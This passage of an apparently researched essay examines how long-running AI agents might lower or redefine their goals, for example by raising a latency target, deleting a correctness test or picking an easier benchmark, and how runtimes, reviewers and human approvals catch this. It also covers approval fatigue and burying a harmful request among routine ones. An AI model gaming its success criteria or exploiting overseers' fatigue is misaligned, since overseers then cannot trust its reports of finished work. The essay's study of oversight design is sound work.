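### What a runtime can still refuse

Despite this objection, a runtime can detect that a proposal departs from a contract without assessing whether the contract is wise. It can reject a proposal that would expand the agent's powers without authorisation or replace the approved goal with an easier one. The agent's three requests at 135 ms show how this would work.

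If the agent proposes a target of 140 ms as a new subgoal, the checker should deny it regardless of the agent's reasons, because a result of 135 ms would satisfy the subgoal but not the contract.

The stock test is safe only if the contract describes the tests precisely. If the contract names the test, or identifies the exact version of the whole suite, removing the test would drop a requirement, so the checker would deny the change. If the contract requires only that "the tests pass", the agent could delete the stock test and still meet the condition.

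The checker should also deny the request for a new benchmark, because a good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on another. It would deny the request even if the new benchmark represented the shop's customers much better than the old one.

The runtime refuses any amendment the agent proposes to its contract, justified or not. It can prevent goal drift without judging whether the amendment is justified, as long as it leaves that decision to somebody with the authority to change the contract. The drawback is that an agent with an unreachable target has to wait for the user.

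The user can avoid some of this waiting by putting conditional terms in the original contract, such as a target that depends on the runtime's own measurement of the payment provider. The target could then change without a new epoch, because the user had already approved the change. How much to settle in advance depends partly on how much harm each change could do. But conditional terms help only with problems that somebody foresaw, and a benchmark that has become outdated without anyone noticing probably isn't one of them.

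Closure has a similar limit. A runtime can check latency and test results if it gets them from a source the agent doesn't control. It can't directly check whether documentation is clear or a design tool is pleasant to use. The contract could require an independent reviewer to accept those parts before the runtime closes the task. That would guarantee a review, but its quality would still depend on the reviewer.

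## Dividing the authority by kind of change

The user, an independent reviewer and a runtime each judge some things well and others badly. One response is to stop looking for a single decider and give each kind of change to whoever is best placed to judge it:

- The working agent changes its methods as it likes.
- The agent or a reviewer settles small questions of meaning and takes larger ones to the user.
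- The user decides on any change to the target, the constraints or the test of success.
- An independent reviewer judges whether the work is finished, and the runtime keeps the task open until the reviewer accepts it.

Dividing authority by kind of change saves the user's time, because an agent may change its method hundreds of times a day and few of those changes affect the contract. It also separates the power to lower a standard from the power to decide that work meets it.

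But somebody first has to sort each change by kind, and that determines who decides on it. If an agent passes off a lower target as a new method, the user never sees the request.

A sorter that is right most of the time may not be good enough for a long task. In an invented example, an agent makes 200 changes, four of which lower the target. The sorter has a 10% chance of missing each of those four, and it wrongly sends 5% of the other 196 to the user. On average, the user sees about 13 requests instead of 200, although nearly three-quarters of them are false alarms. But if the errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that the sorter misses at least one lowered target, and one may be enough to let the agent finish early.

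### How Argus sorts changes

Argus, the system for long research and engineering tasks that *Argus* described in August 2026, relies on this kind of division. Its contract has four parts, written as K = (ι, o, c, v):

- ι is the standing intent, meaning what the user wants throughout the project.
- o is the current objective, meaning what the system is working towards now.
- c is the set of known constraints.
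- v is the set of verification criteria, meaning the tests the work has to pass.

The objective, the constraints and the criteria may change in response to evidence from the work, but the system has to preserve the standing intent. The shop's standing intent might be a checkout fast enough to keep customers from leaving, with 120 ms only the current way of expressing it. But if the shop has promised a partner 120 ms, that number is part of the intent.

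Language models fill four roles. The Planner divides the project into missions (pieces of work with a fixed boundary) and can propose changes to the contract. The Engineer carries out each mission. The Reviewer inspects the files and results, then returns "done", "continue" or "blocked". The Manager looks after the objective and moves the project forwards or backwards through its stages. For a paper, these stages run from initial research to submission.

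*Argus* divides changes to the contract into two tiers. The Manager can freely change what *Argus* calls semantic clauses, exclusions and recorded ambiguities, because it treats clarifying what the user meant as ordinary work. Changing a precise clause or the objective requires a confirmation that identifies exactly which clauses will change, and the software refuses the revision without one. Permission to change the "below 120 ms" clause would therefore not cover the clause on correctness tests.

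The gate depends on how clauses are sorted into semantic and precise, and *Argus* doesn't explain who sorts them. "The correctness tests pass" could be either. Exclusions are a particular worry because a user who rules something out, such as changes to the payment code, usually means it as a firm limit.

Confirmation of an important change can come from either the operator, who is the person in charge of the system, or the Manager, which is a model. The gate therefore stops the Engineer from approving a new target alone, but it doesn't require approval from the user or any other person.

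Argus has a similar weakness in how it closes missions, because the agent that did the work can also judge how much scrutiny it needs. Where policy allows, the Engineer can review its own work instead of calling the Reviewer. The Engineer's prompt limits this to low-risk missions that have passed a test, but the software accepts the Engineer's choice without checking it. In one run of 731 software tasks, Engineers reviewed their own work on more than a third.

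### Two revised objectives

A change of method is easy to recognise when the target stays the same. Argus entered a machine-learning competition to predict the properties of transparent conducting materials, and its first approach had an error of 0.208. The system then switched to a published method and reduced the error to 0.064, just inside the 0.066 limit for a bronze medal. An outside grader scored both attempts against a limit that the system couldn't change.

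*Argus* also reports projects in which the objective itself changed. One was on the Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture, an open mathematical problem about cycles in networks. The Planner chose a test that needed few resources and ruled out one approach, then proposed changing the condition for success from collecting observations to producing a proof. The Manager accepted the change, and later required new missions to build on what the project had already established instead of starting again from an easier fact.

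The project ended with one refuted approach and six results with proofs, one of which tightened a bound from 27 to 25. Only Argus's own Reviewer had checked these results, and the developers don't claim they are new to mathematics.

This revision doesn't look like an excuse, because the system made its own task harder. But raising a target can also harm the user. Someone who wanted a quick survey of the problem would have had to pay for attempts at a proof. A Manager can reasonably approve a stricter objective only if the work stays within the agreed budget.

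The other revision came from one of Argus's six paper-writing projects. This project ran for about 164 hours and looked for a way to reduce hallucination in models that handle images as well as text. The Manager sent the project back seven times in one 12-hour stretch. The system couldn't reproduce some of the work it was testing, some methods behaved exactly like the unmodified model, and others lacked an effect the system had specified in advance.

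The Planner then proposed turning the paper into a study of negative results, and the Manager agreed. The Engineer tested five methods on three benchmarks, producing 4,500 scored results, and found cases where the methods had no effect or made the model worse. Later checks sent the project back twice more for repairs to its evidence, but the new objective stayed the same until the paper was finished.

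### Discovery or retreat?

There are good reasons to call the change to the hallucination paper a discovery. The system had fixed some of its criteria before it saw the results, and the new objective required a substantial experiment. The paper also reported the failures instead of presenting a weak method as a success.

But the change also looks like a retreat to an easier goal. Seven rejections in 12 hours don't show that no method works, and after a run of failures, a paper about failure is much easier to finish than one about a successful method. *Argus* doesn't explain how the system chose the five methods for the final study. If it picked methods it already knew to be weak, a negative result was nearly certain.

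All six projects reached the final submission stage, but several had turned into diagnostic or negative studies after their original hypotheses failed. The completion rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Argus achieved what it originally set out to do.

The answer depends partly on how broadly the user worded the standing intent. The new objective still served the request if the user asked for a sound paper on hallucination, but the system gave up on the request if it was for a method that reduces hallucination. *Argus* doesn't quote the initial objectives, which people outside the system supplied. Based on the published account, the revision was probably both a discovery about the methods and a retreat from the original aim. Only the user could say whether the negative study was worth having instead, but a model approved the change.

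A better record could settle much of this. It would need to include:

- the user's original wording, dated before the first failure
- the conditions for abandoning an approach, also fixed in advance
- the budget remaining when the Planner proposed the change, and the alternatives it considered, including closing the project as out of budget
- the identity of whoever approved the change, and what that person or model had seen
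- a result that would have counted as failure under the new objective

*Argus* argues mathematically for keeping a project's whole history. Let P be the full record of the project and Y the finished product, which anyone can extract from P. For any later decision, the lowest expected loss achievable with P is no higher than with Y, because someone who has P can ignore everything except Y. If two histories lead to the same product but call for different next steps, P is strictly better for at least one decision.

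By this argument, the record contains useful information, but people may still not find it. In one Argus project, the full history was about 384 megabytes, while the working summary was about 3 kilobytes. A user would need a similarly short summary that gives the reasons for a changed objective and links to the evidence.

A record also doesn't constrain the system unless the software checks it before acting. Another of the six papers was finished while its last certification record was still marked "blocked" over a check on the Manager's authority. The developers say the record was out of date, but the project was able to finish with that check unresolved.

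Argus's developers acknowledge that a Manager or operator can approve a bad trade-off and that the standing intent can omit something the user took for granted. They haven't published a controlled study of how well users handle proposed revisions. Expert users told them that much of the system's value came from its refusal to continue with an unclear objective, which brought out constraints the users hadn't stated. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that asking the user can improve the contract as well as protect it.

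### When a plan becomes binding

A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary choice of method as part of the contract. *Argus* calls one form of this "endogenous harnessing", in which the system turns its own earlier decision into a constraint and then obeys it.

The Planner chooses an approach when it knows least about the problem, and writes that approach into a mission. The Engineer treats the mission as its task, and the Reviewer judges the work against it. They can go through many rounds of work and correction, but neither can change the mission, so they must keep following the Planner's first guess even after they learn more about the problem.

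In an internal project to verify a computer system, the Planner required a particular kind of solution, and the Engineer produced it. The Reviewer then found a different check that would have met the same obligation more directly. The Reviewer could reject the work, ask for revisions or refer the problem upwards, but it couldn't redefine the mission, so the better idea was recorded and the task stayed the same. The developers haven't released the underlying material, so nobody outside the team can assess how serious the mistake was.

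The proposed remedy is to make firm limits hard to revise, including limits on who has authority, on granting new trust and on irreversible actions. But any role with contrary evidence should be able to revise a technical choice, such as the approach or the validator (the program that checks the result).

However, letting any role change the validator could be dangerous. In the internal project, the alternative check covered the same obligation, so switching to it changed only the method. The checkout benchmark is also a validator, but replacing it could allow a 135 ms result to pass. Replacing a validator changes the contract, not just the method, if the new one accepts work that the old one would reject.

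*Aion* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system for forecasting and other time-series tasks, gives the agents doing the work more freedom to challenge their instructions. An Orchestrator assigns the work, but the roles that analyse the problem may ask whether it posed the wrong question, and may reorder priorities when they find a more basic problem. One of them, the Interpreter, can also rewrite the questions if the original requirements were underspecified.

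Aion limits the resulting drift by keeping a permanent copy of the user's original request, including any goals, measures of success and things the user ruled out. It stores later clarifications beside the original and doesn't let them overwrite it. A Final Reviewer compares the finished files with the original request, without relying on the Orchestrator's account of the work. If the reviewing roles disagree about whether the task is complete, the Final Reviewer decides.

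Under this arrangement, Argus's Reviewer could have challenged the Planner's approach instead of only judging the result against it. But Zhan and colleagues don't mention requiring the user to approve the Interpreter's rewritten questions. The Final Reviewer can use the original request to notice an unsuitable change, but possibly only after the other roles have worked on it for hours.

Their one case study doesn't test this freedom, because the task stayed the same throughout. They gave the same model a sales-forecasting task with and without Aion, once each. With Aion, the forecast error fell from 1.68 to 0.44, but the run took about 48 minutes instead of 4.5. The improvement came with more checking and a different forecasting method. It is unclear how often agents allowed to question a task would find a real mistake, and how often they would suggest an easier task.

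### Sorting by risk or by approval

Some systems sort changes by their consequences instead. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers:

- *Autonomous* actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent can take them alone.
- *Notify* actions carry medium risk, so the agent proceeds but the operator knows about them.
- *Approve* actions are high-risk or irreversible, so a person must agree first.

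The company writes these tiers as rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. AWS also recommends an automatic filter that rejects clear policy violations and leaves ambiguous cases to people.

The notify tier would suit many clarifications. An agent could record that "the correctness tests" include the nightly ones, tell the user and carry on. If the user disagrees, the agent has wasted some work but hasn't changed the shop's live checkout.

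Risk tiers are less suitable for changes to a target. Replacing 120 with 140 in a file is easy to reverse and causes no immediate harm, so a system that rates only the edit would let the agent make it alone. The harm comes later, when a reviewer accepts the slower checkout. The tier therefore has to reflect what the change would allow, including what the agent could then declare finished.

*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system that keeps separate records for different kinds of authority. One record identifies the task and its current revision. Others show who had permission to create the work, which agent is assigned to it and what action a person has approved. Assigning a task to a different agent therefore doesn't approve that agent's actions or change what the user asked for.

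AZOWL also separates conversation from work. Answering a question about what a report means doesn't create a task, but a formal request to deliver the report does. For the checkout, this would let the user discuss a 140 ms target with the agent without approving it.

In laboratory tests, Hong changed a delivery address after a person had approved the original one. AZOWL's gate stopped the delivery and asked for approval of the new address under the same task, while keeping the original approval on record. This is simpler than starting a new contract for every amendment. It suits a change to one detail, provided the software can identify exactly what the earlier approval covered.

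The evidence is limited to 28 runs on invented cases with simulated services, and the tests didn't check whether the task finished after a second approval. A comparison program built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agent software, also stopped the delivery when the address changed.

A separate test in the same project shows how broad categories can fail. A gate for direct commands accepted a changed target because a person had already approved its category. The test didn't run the command, so it caused no harm. Approval for "performance changes" could similarly let a new latency target through.

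### A test for lowering the standard

Part of the sorting problem has a fairly exact answer. Let A be the set of results that the old contract would accept, and B the set that the new contract would accept. The new contract demands no less than the old one only if every result in B is also in A:

B ⊆ A

Requiring five consecutive benchmark runs below 120 ms passes this test, because any checkout that meets the new condition also meets the old one. Raising the limit to 140 ms fails it, because a checkout at 135 ms meets the new condition but not the old one.

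The test doesn't cover new permissions, because an agent might meet a stricter target by accessing systems the user never mentioned. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes that information found during the work may fill in details of authority the user has already granted, but can't create new authority. For example, if the user allows the agent to edit the checkout code, the agent can work out which files contain it, but can't treat a note in one of those files as permission to edit the accounting system.

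This rule wouldn't catch the 140 ms target either, because the agent could work towards it with the same files and tools. A reliable way to sort changes must therefore check separately whether a change lets the agent do more and whether it requires less of the result. The checker Zhu and Wang propose does both, but only for contracts written in a form a program can compare.

Most user requests are in prose, so A may have several reasonable versions. "The checkout benchmark" might refer to either of two programs in the shop's files. Choosing the one that is easier to pass can lower the standard, even though the choice looks like a clarification.

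A cautious rule would let the agent settle an ambiguity only if its answer satisfies every plausible reading. For example, the agent could test the checkout on both benchmarks and require both results to be below 120 ms. If that would take much more work or be impossible, the agent should ask the user. This rule is somewhat slower, but it stops the agent from choosing whichever reading its work already satisfies.

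Somebody still has to decide which readings of a request are plausible. A reviewer that hasn't seen the results could do this, since it wouldn't know which reading would let the work pass. Some requests would be too vague for the reviewer to tell, and the user should decide those.

### Sorting the requests at 135 ms

The agent's request for a 140 ms target is the easiest to classify because it changes a number in the contract. Argus would require a confirmation that names the clause, and here the user should give it.

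Dropping the slow correctness test removes the requirement for a stock check, so the decision belongs to the user or the manager who owns that requirement, even though it looks more like a change of method. Moving the test to another file or making it run faster would be a change of method, if it still checked the same thing. The risk tier should reflect the possible sales of out-of-stock goods, even though a deleted test is easy to restore.

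The request for a new benchmark is the hardest to classify. Suppose the agent asks only to record that "the checkout benchmark" means the newer of two programs, and presents this as a clarification rather than a change to the benchmark. No number in the contract changes. Under Argus's gate, the Manager might treat the phrase as a recorded ambiguity and settle the question freely. But if the existing code scores 135 ms on the older program and 118 ms on the newer one, choosing the newer one would complete the task.

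If the user meant the newer program all along, the request is a clarification and the checkout has met its target. If the user meant the older one, the request lowers the standard. A sorter can't determine which is true from the wording, but it can detect that the answer would change the verdict, and that is enough reason to ask the user.

### Who proposes, decides and enforces

Current products use a simpler division, in which the agent can report on its goal but can't rewrite it. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of Codex's source code, reports that the agent's tool for creating goals doesn't work if the conversation already has one, so the agent can't use it to replace a difficult goal with an easier one. The analysis also found that the agent can mark a goal as "complete" or "blocked", whereas *Codex CLI /goal*, a blog post from May 2026, mentions only completion.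 The two may describe different versions of Codex.

OpenClaw also lets its agent mark a goal complete or blocked, and leaves replacing it to the operator. In Claude Code, a second model judges whether the goal has been met. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the software also clears the goal without that model's verdict if a turn fails on an error that the user has to fix.

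The table shows who can approve an amendment and who can declare the work successful. The agents in Codex and Claude Code can suggest an amendment in conversation, but neither product has a formal procedure for doing so.

| Design | Proposes an amendment | Decides on it | Decides that the work is done | Enforces the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | User, or agent in conversation | User, by setting another goal | Working agent | Goal software |
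| Claude Code (Anthropic) | User, or agent in conversation | User, by setting another goal | Second model | Goal software |
| Argus (*Argus*) | Planner | Operator or Manager | Reviewer, or Engineer on some low-risk missions | Contract gate and Manager's control of stages |
| Runtime authorization (Zhu and Wang) | Agent or user, outside the running task | User, by approving a new contract | Checker, using the closing condition | Gate before each protected action |

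## How reliable human approval is in long runs

Codex, Claude Code and the runtime that Zhu and Wang propose all leave it to the user to decide whether to amend the objective. This gives the user little control unless they read each request, understand it and decide on its merits. But in a long run, the user may have already answered dozens of requests, lost track of the work hours ago, or fallen asleep.

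### What approval rates show

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

A rate that high could mean that users click without reading, or that nearly every request is harmless. Suppose one request in 100 deserves refusal. A user who approves 97 of them may have refused the bad one and two harmless ones, or refused three harmless ones and approved the bad one. Both users have the same approval rate, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad. The simplest way to know is to insert a bad request deliberately.

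Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model rather than the user judges each risky action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

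Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so real users may well be more careful. The decline over a session probably reflects fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest.

Users respond differently when the agent asks about the direction of the work. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that they don't approve plans automatically, though not that they reject the right ones. A request to change an objective is closer to a plan than to a command, so human approval of amendments may be more reliable than the 13.6% figure suggests.

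Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. The user had enabled automatic approval in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

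jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, reports that use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing that setting to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. The two trends are compatible, because experienced users may stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, though this only works while they are watching.

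Companies can test their approvers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. It recommends measuring how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by testers, which the software will block even if someone approves them. The shop could occasionally send its manager a fake request to drop a payment test.

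### More work than people can read

Accepting finished code takes far more effort than approving a command. Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

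Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. AI caused only part of that rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is about a 1.5-fold increase. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. People had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and they approved most of the extra work without comment. The share of pull requests covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

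Yet quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier work did not rise. Perhaps much of the earlier review had added little. But these measures miss defects that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain, and a steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. They would also miss many false completions, since developers wouldn't undo a change just because it made the checkout a quarter faster instead of a third.

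This was one company, unusually enthusiastic about AI, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written it. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, although projects merged the agents' pull requests faster.

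People also seem to choose which reviews to skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost no pull requests without review. Projects that do skip reviews skip them for 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of their test pull requests, apparently because they consider tests less risky. This is usually a sensible way to save attention, but it would fail for the checkout, where removing the stock test could be the most harmful of the agent's three requests.

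### Why people miss mistakes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that poor oversight comes more from the design of the task than from careless users. It draws on decades of research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. An approval request creates both problems because the user sees the agent's proposal first and often has nothing else to look at.

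Oversight can also weaken the skills it depends on. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. An engineer who has let agents maintain the checkout for a year will find it harder to judge whether 120 ms is out of reach. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on AI agents is still emerging, so the long-term loss of skill is plausible but not established.

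In a 2022 critique of rules that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people generally can't do what the rules ask. He said the rules therefore give false reassurance and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed systems. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. By that standard, a user's approval is weak evidence that a change to an agent's objective was justified, unless the organization has tested whether its users refuse bad changes.

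User studies show how people make mistakes even when they are trying to check an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent together reached a wrong answer in ten of 12 completed attempts. On another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping basket and believed this, although the basket held only two.

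Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The 140 ms request is particularly risky for this reason, because it arrives after six hours of reasonable-looking work. Participants' idea of a correct result also shifted as the agent progressed, so a user who approves an amendment late in a run may be accepting what they have got used to rather than what the business needs.

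### When a decision has no effect

A good decision has no effect if the software ignores it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approved work gets done and rejected work stays undone. They gave each of three models 100 cases from a simulated shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and checked the shop's records instead of trusting the agent's report.

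The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, but left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one case, the agent cancelled one order, then asked again about a second cancellation the user had already approved. In another, it stopped to report a price difference and ask for confirmation. That was arguably the right thing to do, so seven is a slight overcount of clear mistakes.

The software around the models caused larger failures. When a user approved two cancellations in a single reply, Google's toolkit for building agents lost one of them in all three tasks, whichever model it used. It kept both when the user replied to each separately. CrewAI, another toolkit, recorded every approval but failed to resume half of the approved steps after certain pauses.

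Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects applications to automate tasks. They selected 100 with approval steps, of which 59 allowed a fair comparison. Four carried out the protected action after the user pressed "Reject". Three of these sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post without checking the user's answer. The fourth followed its path for rejected requests, but that path recorded the request as "Approved".

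The researchers looked for cases likely to expose problems, so these numbers don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary use. But they are a reason for developers to test both approval and refusal. If the shop refuses the 140 ms target, someone should confirm that the contract target is still 120 ms and that the software tests against it.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can also take effect after the reasons for it no longer apply. In one of the banking tests by Deng and colleagues, a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the reserve, but the software still made the transfer in all four runs with each model.

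An approval is stale if it is still on record after the facts or rules behind it have changed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before payment. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies paying the claim.

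Their solution separates the approval, a permanent record of a decision, from an "allowance", the current permission to act on it. It works as follows:

1. The software records the facts, evidence, rules and authority on which the decision depended.
2. It issues an allowance that lasts only while all of these stay the same.
3. If one changes, the allowance lapses and the software reconsiders the action. The old allowance doesn't revive even if the original value returns.
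4. Immediately before the action, the software checks the allowance again, without leaving a gap in which another change could slip through.

Suppose the user accepts 140 ms for the checkout because the payment provider takes 125 ms. The approval should record the 125 ms measurement. If the provider upgrades its service overnight and cuts its time to 60 ms, the agent should have to ask again before closing the task at 135 ms. The original approval stays on record to show that the user's decision was reasonable when it was made.

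Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 scripted cases, 15 of which contained an approval that later became invalid. A comparison system let 15 of 23 improper actions take effect, while theirs let through one, which became improper only after the software had sent it. The comparison favours their design because they deliberately built the other system never to recheck approvals. They acknowledge that a simpler system could catch many of the same problems by applying current rules just before each action.

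Rechecking also creates more work for people. The new system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, while the comparison system sent five. Rechecking an approval only when a relevant fact changes helps. In a separate test with many irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as important reconsidered its decisions 74 times, while the selective version never did. But if someone forgets to list a relevant fact, the selective version will keep an approval in force after that fact changes.

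### What people still contribute

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That is good evidence that people contribute to long tasks, but weaker evidence that approval prompts help, because supplying a missing fact or redirecting a failed approach is different from deciding whether to accept a proposal.

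People also know what they meant, which is hard for software to infer. When Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to it overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode may be worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

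A person is therefore bad at spotting one dangerous command among hundreds, but may be the only one who can answer a question about the objective, such as why the target was 120 ms. The evidence supports asking people such questions, as long as the questions are rare enough to get their attention.

### Asking fewer questions

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how asking more often could make an agent less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a set capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%:

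reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is right only half the time after 50 reviews. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Asking the reviewer about every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about only the riskiest 64% of the actions let through 42%. Asking about even fewer would have been worse, because the software would have allowed more dangerous actions without review.

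Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the exact numbers mean little. But the simulation shows why routine questions can make later approvals less reliable, even when each question takes only a second. It also shows how an attacker could hide a harmful request among harmless ones. An agent could have the same effect without intending to deceive, by asking 40 questions about file names before it asks for approval of a 140 ms target.

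Asking users only about amendments would sharply reduce the number of questions. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users would also consider amendments more carefully, though no study here tests that directly. This approach also depends on correctly identifying which changes are amendments.

The timing of checks matters as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair the agents' mistakes. The study compared a single check at the end with checks at intermediate points, which a model chose by weighing the time needed for each check against the time needed to redo work. Intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study is about saving time, but the same timing could also help users refuse bad amendments. If the agent discovers in the second hour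 that the payment provider takes 125 ms, it should raise the problem then, before four more hours of work make the lower target look like the only sensible choice.

### Showing the consequence

A user who gets fewer requests still needs the right evidence for each. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows what went into the file.

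Each participant used one of four kinds of approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
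| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, though they took about twice as long to decide. It is less certain that stating the consequence helps beyond providing the log. After adjustment, the improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but plausible values ranged from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a real user would see, so fatigue and habit had little chance to develop.

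Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They did no better than with the log when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

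The statement of consequences must also come from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues' software builds it from a record of the agent's actions, without using the agent's own account. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the user would not have seen about one in nine. To warn the user about the stock check, the software would also need information about which code the slow test protects.

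### When nobody answers

Some requests will arrive when the user is away, so the software needs a default. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, auto mode ends the process. This prevents the agent from trying variations until one gets through, but a few mistaken blocks can also end a long run and waste its work.

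While a request for an amendment goes unanswered, the old contract stays in force, and the agent can keep working under it or pause. The better choice depends on whether useful work remains. If the payment provider really makes 120 ms impossible, continuing until morning achieves nothing. Anthropic's three-agent build cost about $200 for six hours, so seven wasted hours at that rate would cost around $230. Pausing would only delay the work.

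But pausing isn't always safe. If the agent has already released a change that is causing orders to fail, waiting seven hours for permission to undo it would do more harm than undoing it right away. The user should approve such emergency measures in advance, or name somebody else who can. This exception should cover restoring the previous version of the checkout, but not lowering the target the new version has to meet.

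Silence shouldn't count as acceptance of finished work either, so the software should stop spending money and leave the work as submitted until somebody checks it. If the budget runs out before the user answers a request for a lower target, the verdict should be "out of budget", with the request still open. The software should measure the payment provider's response time again before showing the user that request in the morning, because an approval based on the previous night's figure could already be out of date.

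## How well reviewers and tests recognise finished work

People can closely read only a small part of what agents produce, so in many long runs a model reviewer or a written test will decide whether the work is finished. A reviewer is useful only if it can tell finished work from work that merely looks finished, and the same is true of the tests in a runtime's contract. Researchers can measure how often reviewers and tests are wrong by using tasks whose correct verdict they can establish another way.

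### What Argus's reviewer accepted

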